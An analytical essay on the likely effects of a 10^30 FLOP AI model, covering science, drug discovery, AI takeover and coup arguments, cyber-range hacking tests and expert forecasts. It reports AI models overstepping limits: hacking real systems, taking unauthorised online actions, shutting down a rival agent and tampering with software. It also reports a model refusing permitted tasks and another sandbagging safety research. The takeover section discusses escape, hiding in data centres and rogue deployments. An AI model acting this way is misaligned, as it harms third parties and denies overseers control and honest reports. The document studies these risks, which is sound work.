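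Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how academic mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, the Google system that also improved parts of Google's training code, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. Reporting only the 23 improvements would have made the system look much better.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes one important failure. An unreleased version of Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, but it improved a known bound on how many of the zeta function's zeros obey the hypothesis.

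It is also hard to know what people would have done without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still checking it. If the proof is correct, AI may have brought the year's most famous result forward by only months.

### From the computer to the laboratory

Biology has few checks as quick as Lean. Anthropic recently described how six organisations used Claude to develop drugs. One of them, Divergence Labs, wants to treat food allergies by removing an antibody called IgE from immune cells. The standard medicine neutralises only the IgE in the blood. The company needs a molecule that binds tightly to IgE and helps pull it off the cells.

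Claude turned this goal into a detailed plan and, working mostly alone, designed about 35,000 candidate antibodies in a month, according to Inc. Russia. In the first laboratory tests, three bound to IgE and 20 detached it from immune cells, three of those 20 better than the standard medicine. Divergence now has to combine both functions in one molecule and has not tested any of the candidates in people.

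Claude suggested changes to two antibody fragments, and BigHat Biosciences' automated laboratory made and tested about 1,010 versions in multiple rounds over ten weeks. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* reports that the best version of the cancer-targeting fragment bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the original and stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher. A version of the other fragment clumped more than 100 times more slowly than the original.

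These are real laboratory gains, but the two projects also show that designing molecules can be much faster than testing them. At BigHat's rate of about 100 versions a week, testing 35,000 designs would take almost seven years. Laboratories can screen thousands of molecules in one batch, though they usually learn less about each. Tens of millions of copies of a 10^30 FLOP model would add to the backlog of untested designs unless they were much better at choosing which ones to test.

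The most advanced project took under 18 months to get from an idea to encouraging results in mice. The founder and only employee of Mithril Medicine, which works on two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, used Claude to organise work at 11 outside laboratories. Even if further tests go well, human trials can't start before late 2028. Running such a programme alone is impressive, but the founder now works at Anthropic, which sells Claude and chose which projects to describe.

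AI can also suggest what to test. The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, Penadés recalls describing the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent, before the team had published its answer. Within two days the agent returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. Having that idea at the start could have saved years, but the team would still have had to do the experiments that showed it was right and the other four were not.

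### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

A survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK suggests that this gap is common. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that AI saved the scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

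Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking AI output, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. If the seven hours do not already allow for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking gains a little over five hours, or about 12% of a 45-hour week. Hall also notes that the participants came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The participants estimated their own time savings, and such estimates were badly wrong in METR's first trial with software developers.

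The backlog could grow even if scientists had no more good ideas than before. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu says the survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. If so, AI could increase the number of findings while making the average finding less important.

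Other evidence points to desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* (2026) describes a survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and reports, and 1% in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material.

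Robots could relieve part of this shortage. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that existing automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Such laboratories can also be extremely expensive. More of them would let scientists run more experiments at once, but would not make a cell divide or a mouse age any faster.

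### Decades of biology in a few years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He meant AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of copies. A model trained with 10^30 FLOP might be that capable, and could plausibly be run as that many copies.

Clinical trials are the hardest part of this prediction to reconcile with past experience. BIO, a US biotechnology trade association, and its research partners measured how long each stage took, and how many candidates passed it, between 2011 and 2020:

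| Stage | Average length | Candidates that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 (mainly safety) | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 (first good evidence of benefit) | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 (large trials) | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

If the work before trials takes another five years and AI cuts that time to zero, the total falls from 15.5 years to 10.5, which makes development only about 1.5 times as fast. At these speeds, a drug that AI designed on the first day of Amodei's period would reach patients just after the period ended.

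Better drugs would help more than faster design. If AI doubled the success rate in Phase 2, the share of candidates that reach patients would rise from 7.9% to about 16%. Trials could also get shorter. Amodei argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Covid vaccines went from a published virus genome to emergency approval in under a year, helped by large effects, fast-spreading infections and governments that paid for factories in advance.

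Showing that a drug prevents dementia for five years takes at least five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign such as a blood test. Engineering has similar delays, since factories take years to build and a new kind of engine has to run for a long time before engineers know how it wears. Amodei already allowed for slow experiments when he predicted a tenfold speedup. That speedup seems possible for laboratory discoveries, but much less likely for approved treatments within the first ten years.

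Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* makes a more modest forecast. It extends trends on existing benchmarks, and predicts that AI will write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians formalise rough proofs and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. The forecast for mathematics already looks far too low. Epoch thinks AI will be able to transform several sciences, but that the full effects may not come until after 2030.

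### Signs that all of science was speeding up

A research funder could test whether AI speeds up science as a whole by giving some randomly chosen laboratories much more AI and others an equal amount of money for experiments. It would then count the findings that independent laboratories reproduced within, say, five years. If the laboratories with more AI did better even in biology and materials science, experiments would limit progress less than they now appear to.

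Phase 2 trials could provide earlier evidence for medicine, because most drugs fail at that stage. At the past success rate, about 29 of 100 candidates would pass, and chance alone would rarely take the number outside 20 to 38. If 58 of 100 AI-designed drugs passed, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. Companies might still have chosen easier diseases, so the comparison should use other drugs for the same conditions and include every AI-designed candidate that entered a trial.

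## How AI could shift power without fast growth

New medicines and automated offices would eventually show up in economic statistics, but a change in who holds power might not, because GDP measures how much an economy produces regardless of who controls it. GDP also poorly measures what a state can do, because an army's services aren't sold in a market and statisticians mostly value them at cost. If machines did the work of a $50 billion army for $5 billion, measured output would fall by $45 billion until the soldiers found other jobs. But the government would be stronger, because it would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse an order.

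A lasting change of this kind could still matter as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which changed who could rule as well as how much people produced. Farming gave rulers grain to tax and store. Industry made rulers depend on factory workers and mass armies, which gave ordinary people bargaining power and helped them win the vote. If rulers stopped needing these workers and soldiers, ordinary people could lose that power.

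AI systems might gain control themselves (an AI takeover), or a small group of people might use AI to gain control (an AI-enabled coup).

### The argument for an AI takeover

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful versions of this argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns AI systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as research, engineering, political strategy or persuasion.
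- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model is reasonably accurate about what the system could achieve by gaining power over people.

Kokotajlo's short answer to his reader in 2021 was that OmegaStar and an office built from GPT-7 would have all three. Carlsmith's argument then has six premises. He gave each a rough probability of being true by 2070, assuming that the ones before it were true:

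| Premise | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
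| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A takeover would transform the world whether or not it was a catastrophe, so only the first five premises matter here. For a 10^30 FLOP model that had the three properties and people wanted to deploy, Carlsmith's probabilities for the remaining three premises multiply to about 10%. These are one person's guesses, but they show where people disagree.

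A major question is whether developers can build AI systems that don't seek power. Power is useful for almost any objective. A system is more likely to finish a project if it has more money and computers, and if nobody switches it off. Developers can train a system not to seek power, but they can't test it in every situation it will meet.

### Whether numbers alone would be enough

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AIs could defeat humanity even if they were no better than people at anything. He assumes that each copy is about as capable as a person working remotely, that there are several hundred million copies, and that they coordinate against humanity. He compares them to a huge, skilled and hostile population on another planet that can reach Earth only through the internet.

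This is less convincing for a model at the Chinchilla ratio, which would have 17 million copies. Karnofsky's copies outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one, but 17 million would outnumber them by only about eight to one. However, if each year software became three times as efficient and the owner's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold, the number of copies would rise 7.5-fold a year and pass the world's working-age population in just under three years.

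People would have to build those chips, supply the electricity and leave the machines on. Karnofsky expects them to because AI would be profitable. He suggests AIs could then make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work, or recruit people to rent other servers for them.

The model's size would make escape difficult. The 91-trillion-parameter version is 46 terabytes, which would take more than four days to copy over a one-gigabit connection. A company that limited outgoing traffic would have a good chance of noticing the transfer. Running the model would take about 570 H100s and half a megawatt of power, so it couldn't hide on ordinary computers. But that is only 0.03% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so hiding inside the developer's own data centres seems easier than escaping from them.

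It could also become harder to switch AI off. Shutting down a chatbot is easy, but a government might hesitate to shut down the systems that run its hospitals, payments and air defences.

Rival AI systems might keep each other in check, but Karnofsky argues that this wouldn't help if they cooperated against people. Some evidence suggests they may not cooperate. Anthropic had several Claude agents share a workspace and compete for resources, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Even AIs from the same developer may fight over resources, which is worrying in itself but makes a worldwide alliance of AIs less likely.

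### The argument for an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a few people could take control of a country. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. To seize power and keep it, leaders have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse.
2. AI will be able to do those people's work.
3. AI will obey whoever controls it, even when the orders are illegal.
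4. A small group can gain that control before anyone else can stop it.

History supports the first premise well. In August 1991 several Soviet leaders tried to take power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the attempt collapsed within three days. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts, about half of which succeeded. Even successful plotters depended on soldiers and officials who could later turn against them.

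A GPT-style system could replace officials sooner than soldiers. Suppose a country's 50 million adults each produce 10,000 tokens a day in messages and phone calls. A copy that reads 10 tokens a second can read 864,000 a day, so about 580,000 copies could read everything. That is 3% of the 17 million copies, and a much smaller model could probably do the reading. Replacing soldiers would take robots or autonomous weapons, though perhaps not many, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

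An AI's developer partly controls whether it would obey. A head of state could openly demand systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and later versions might inherit that loyalty as they spread through the government and the army.

Today's models refuse some orders. ITmedia reports that Mythos 5 sometimes resisted permitted tasks that it judged unethical. Anthropic worries that such behaviour makes the model hard to predict, but it could help stop a coup, as Soviet troops did in 1991 when they refused orders. This protection is weak if the plotters control the model's training, because they can train it not to refuse.

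Rival companies and governments are better protection against a coup than against a united AI takeover, because they have their own reasons to resist a coup. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was about four months behind the leading models on narrow hacking tasks. It also estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model with a four-month lead could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long, which is probably not enough to overpower everyone else.

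If AI made research ten times as fast, however, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months do now, and the leading company's AI could complete tasks several hundred times as long as its rivals' AI could. The protection that rivals offer therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research. The leading company might also keep its best model secret.

A coup could also turn into an AI takeover, because plotters who replaced their soldiers and officials with AI would have few people left to check whether the AI was still obeying them.

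### Breaking into defended networks

Hacking would help with both a takeover and a coup, because it could give access to servers, money and secrets. It is also one of the few relevant abilities that researchers can test directly, which AISI does with simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of these networks, The Last Ones, and AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

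AISI then tested models on Zero Energy, a much harder network that had taken five months to build. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget. In December it announced that two OpenAI models had succeeded without help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, 12 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

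The Zero Energy cyber range has modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave the models a goal but didn't tell them how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. The compute used to train a 10^30 FLOP model at the Chinchilla ratio would be enough for about 74 million runs with that many tokens each.

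The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no human or AI was watching for intruders and responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. AISI described this as a "position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

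For a takeover, the extra access matters less than the lack of defenders, because an AI company's own agents already work inside its network. Defenders who noticed the intrusion early in those 15 hours might have stopped it.

Tests on real software and hardware show rapid progress but more failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, which includes the ability to attack well-defended targets in new ways when given only a broad goal.

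A software flaw leads to an attack only if somebody exploits it. But AI could be increasing attacks even if the share of known flaws that are exploited stays low and steady. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of known flaws, and AI doubles the number of known flaws from 50,000 to 100,000. At the same 1%, the number exploited doubles from 500 to 1,000. Some attacks also take a long time to discover, so the measured share may be too low.

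Defenders can use AI as well. They can search their own code for flaws before attackers do, though they also have to install the fixes everywhere. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the UK government is testing leading models in its own cyber defence. If both sides have equally good models, neither may gain much. The most dangerous case is a new model attacking its own developer, because the AI that monitors it may be older and weaker.

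### Whether a model would try to gain power

A coup requires only people who want power, and many people do, whereas an AI takeover requires AI systems to seek power against their developers' wishes. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Rose Hadshar found strong theoretical arguments that this could happen but no public example of an AI system doing it.

AI models have now broken into real systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computers during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incident as serious. The models may have treated the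 targets as part of the simulation, so these cases are weak evidence that the models would knowingly harm anyone.

That excuse is weaker for a separate incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took several unauthorised actions online after AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both the company's own security failures and its models' behaviour, including a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. AISI later found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered with software that others rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

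These models crossed boundaries to complete their tasks, not to rule anyone. Carlsmith expects power-seeking to begin this way. The uncertainty is whether a model would go from breaking a rule during a task to secretly pursuing control for months.

A paper by Anthropic researchers gives some reason to doubt that step. It found that as tasks get harder, models' mistakes become more scattered and less like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The researchers therefore expect something closer to industrial accidents than to a planned takeover. Kinne (2026) objects in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that the researchers measured consistency on tests with known correct answers, which differ greatly from open-ended work. The Zero Energy runs also show that a model can consistently pursue an assigned goal for 15 hours. That is a stronger reason to worry about a coup, where people would supply the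 goal, than about an AI takeover.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked for this danger in agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It focused on rogue deployments, in which agents keep running without their developer's knowledge or permission, and concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small one.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers weren't confident that their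 methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

This conclusion may not hold for a 10^30 FLOP model, which would use about 1,000 times the estimated training compute of Claude Mythos Preview and probably much better methods. If the risk is low mainly because the model's abilities are weak, a more capable model could pose more risk even if it were no more inclined to seek power. To call the larger model safe, its developer would need good evidence that it doesn't seek power or that people could stop it if it did.

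Tests on smaller models may not provide that evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Behaviour can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research, which its predecessor hardly did. The limits on ability may not last long either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated AI research.

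### Early signs

The most useful signs would come before Kokotajlo's "point of no return". One sign of a possible takeover would be an AI agent that obtained money, passwords or computing power beyond what its task needed and hid this from its developer. A single case might be an accident, but repeated cases would be much more serious if they happened in ordinary work, involved several companies' models and couldn't be explained by a setup mistake.

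Companies could also test their monitoring by having agents secretly attempt harmless sabotage and counting how many attempts the monitors catch. If the share caught fell with each new model, control would be weakening even if no real sabotage had occurred. Another test would be to switch off a company's or ministry's AI for a day. If everyone there considers this too risky to try, being able to switch the AI off already protects them less than it seems to.

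Most warning signs of a coup would be decisions by people. A government might give AI control of weapons or police work without requiring it to refuse illegal orders, or let one official change its instructions without anyone else's approval. An AI company might let a few executives or officials use its strongest model while denying access to auditors and legislators. Courts and legislatures could still reverse these decisions as long as the soldiers and officials who enforce their rulings were human.

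## Expert surveys and forecasts

Researchers have asked thousands of people when AI will match human workers and what would then happen to jobs and growth, but no large survey has covered what a 10^30 FLOP model would do. The answers show where informed people disagree, but not who is right.

### All tasks or all jobs

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Both questions were about when this would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it.

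| Machines outperform people at | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the 50% dates for the two are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupation version first asked about four specific jobs, including surgeon, and then asked respondents to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. This may have made respondents think more about the obstacles to automation.

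Forecasts on the every-task question also depended on a subtler change in how it was asked. People asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while people asked for the chance by certain fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. The often-quoted date of 2047 averages over both groups' answers.

The survey also covered two of the other routes. The median researcher gave about even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI doing nearly all research. Of 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one the median researcher thought less likely than not. But 73% thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern.

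This remains the standard survey of AI researchers. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 follow-up "should be out soon", in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still used the 2023 figures.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the closest thing to a successor, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The panel considered AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

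The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050. Together, these answers imply a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The definition leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to meet than "every task", but the date is no earlier than the one from 2023. This may be partly because the AI has to be on sale and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies.

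Predicting what share of a panel will give an answer is also different from predicting how likely that answer is to be true. In the panel's first round, in 2025, experts on average expected 23% of panellists to judge at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The institute at first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after criticism. The two differ because someone who is sure that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" sees almost no chance that a majority will.

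### What economists expect from very capable AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on what would happen to the US economy if AI became extremely capable. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

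Respondents first forecast the future they expected, then made separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Respondents were reminded that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or technical difficulties might delay its use.

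| Median forecast for about 2050 | Growth in the expected future | Growth after rapid progress | Adults in the labour force after rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |

About 62% of American adults are in the labour force. Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall that economists forecast, or about 10 million jobs. Economists also expected workers' share of output to fall from about 55% to 45% after rapid progress, which would be a clear sign that AI was replacing labour. But no group's median forecast was close to explosive growth. Even the AI specialists typically gave only a 10% chance of growth above 9.3%.

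A later round of the panel gave similar results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 after rapid AI progress, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth. For developing economies, the median forecast was close to 6%, about their average growth rate in the 2000s. Some panellists thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

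The economists' 3.5% forecast is surprisingly low, given that it assumes a world that has had AI able to do most tasks for 20 years. It would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the future they actually expect. In the worked model of bottleneck tasks, AI could achieve that by making only a fifth of tasks free, even if the displaced workers did nothing else.

Cost might explain a slow start, because an employer saves little by using AI that costs as much as a person. But if computing power per dollar kept growing by a factor of 1.35 a year, the computing for the same work would be about 400 times cheaper by 2050 (1.35^20). In their written explanations, the economists instead emphasised slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power. These are good reasons to expect a delay,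 but weaker reasons to expect nearly ordinary growth two decades later.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey's forecasting page displayed historical data prominently, so people's forecasts may have stayed too close to it. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct for every difference between people willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts and their colleagues.

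Respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh the obstacles, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Some doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or its effects

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the total variance in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030 into four parts:

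| Source of variance | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts. About 98% of the disagreement between economists (16.1 / 16.4) is about what happens to growth at a given level of AI progress. Some of this could still be disagreement about AI, since two people might imagine different systems when they read the same description, but respondents' explanations suggest that most of them pictured something similar.

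The result also depends on whom the survey asked. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, which is roughly the spread among the middle half of the economists. If both expect growth of 3.3% after rapid progress and 2.5% otherwise, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.1 percentage points (0.13 × 0.8). If both instead expected 30% growth after rapid progress, their forecasts would differ by 3.6 points. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress matters little among these economists because most think even rapid progress would change growth only modestly. Cunningham could still be right about people who expect capable AI to cause explosive growth.

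A much smaller survey supports the same conclusion. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They defined this as two years in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

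When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' barely moved. Tests of what AI can do could therefore settle much of that disagreement. The groups remained far apart on the effects. For each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Only 18 people took part, so the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast between the two kinds of question is large.

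Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at leading companies. This may be because company researchers know more about unreleased models, or because people who expect explosive progress are more likely to join AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. That share can't be generalised to all AI researchers, because the 25 came from 182 people invited, many of whom were chosen because they had written about the subject or been recommended by other participants.

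### How forecasts have turned out

Forecasts about AI's abilities have often been too cautious. In 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it at least 81%. In November 2026 Alpöge, working with Claude, found a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof has passed independent checks in Lean.

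Shorter-term forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before that survey had finished.

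Other forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI found that their median forecast for 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, where the actual score was 40.7%, but that it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters overestimated how much the public would care about AI but underestimated AI companies' revenue, so people do not always overestimate AI's economic effects.

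Longer forecasts are more relevant to 10^30 FLOP, and one from 2020 is detailed enough to score. In a LessWrong discussion about when a GPT model might be transformative, one person gave a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2040. "Transformative" here meant permanently multiplying world economic growth by three to ten. The forecaster also described how the middle, 2030 scenario would unfold:

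| Forecast | Expected date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft releases the first trillion-parameter model | 2020 | Slightly late, and from Google (January 2021) |
| Nvidia is worth $1 trillion | 2021 to 2022 | Late (2023) |
| Personal virtual assistants are common | End of 2023 | Mostly true: ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users |
| Call centres and similar work are completely automated | End of 2023 | Has not happened |
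| Cars can drive themselves anywhere | End of 2023 | Has not happened |
| A model has 100 trillion parameters | 2024 | No known example |
| AI writes new mathematical proofs | 2024 | Late: the major results came in 2026 |
| Companies build supercomputers for $1 billion to $10 billion | 2025 to 2026 | True: Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion |
| Nvidia is worth $5 trillion | 2025 to 2026 | True (October 2025) |
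| World output grows by 5% to 10% a year | Soon afterwards | Has not happened: growth is still about 3% |
| World output grows by 30% to 40% a year | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due |

The forecast was closer on compute than the missing 100-trillion-parameter model suggests. A calculation in the same discussion put that model's training at 4,000 exaFLOP-days, where an exaFLOP-day is a day of computing at 10^18 FLOP per second:

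4,000 × 10^18 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Grok 4 exceeded that in 2025, a year later than forecast. The forecast parameter count was wrong because the 2020 scaling law favoured much larger models than the Chinchilla law did. Under the 2020 law, ten times the compute supports five times the parameters. By that law, the 5-quadrillion-parameter model that might transform the world around 2030 would take about 9 × 10^28 FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of 10^30.

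The predictions about AI's abilities and investment in AI mostly came true, often a year or two late, but those about jobs and growth did not. The forecaster knew that some economists expected human factors to slow growth, but thought this unlikely. On the evidence so far, the economists were right about the timing. Their forecasts for much more capable AI remain untested, because today's models still can't do most whole jobs. These results cover a single forecast from 2020, and others from that year may have done better or worse.

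The forecaster's dates now imply less than a 50% chance of transformation by the end of 2030. If the probability rose evenly from 10% at the end of 2024 to 50% at the end of 2030, it would have reached about 23% by the end of 2026. Since no transformation has happened, the remaining chance is (50 − 23) / (100 − 23), or about 35%. This adjusts only for the time that has passed. Someone who gives more weight to the new proofs than to the call centres that haven't been automated could reasonably estimate a higher chance.
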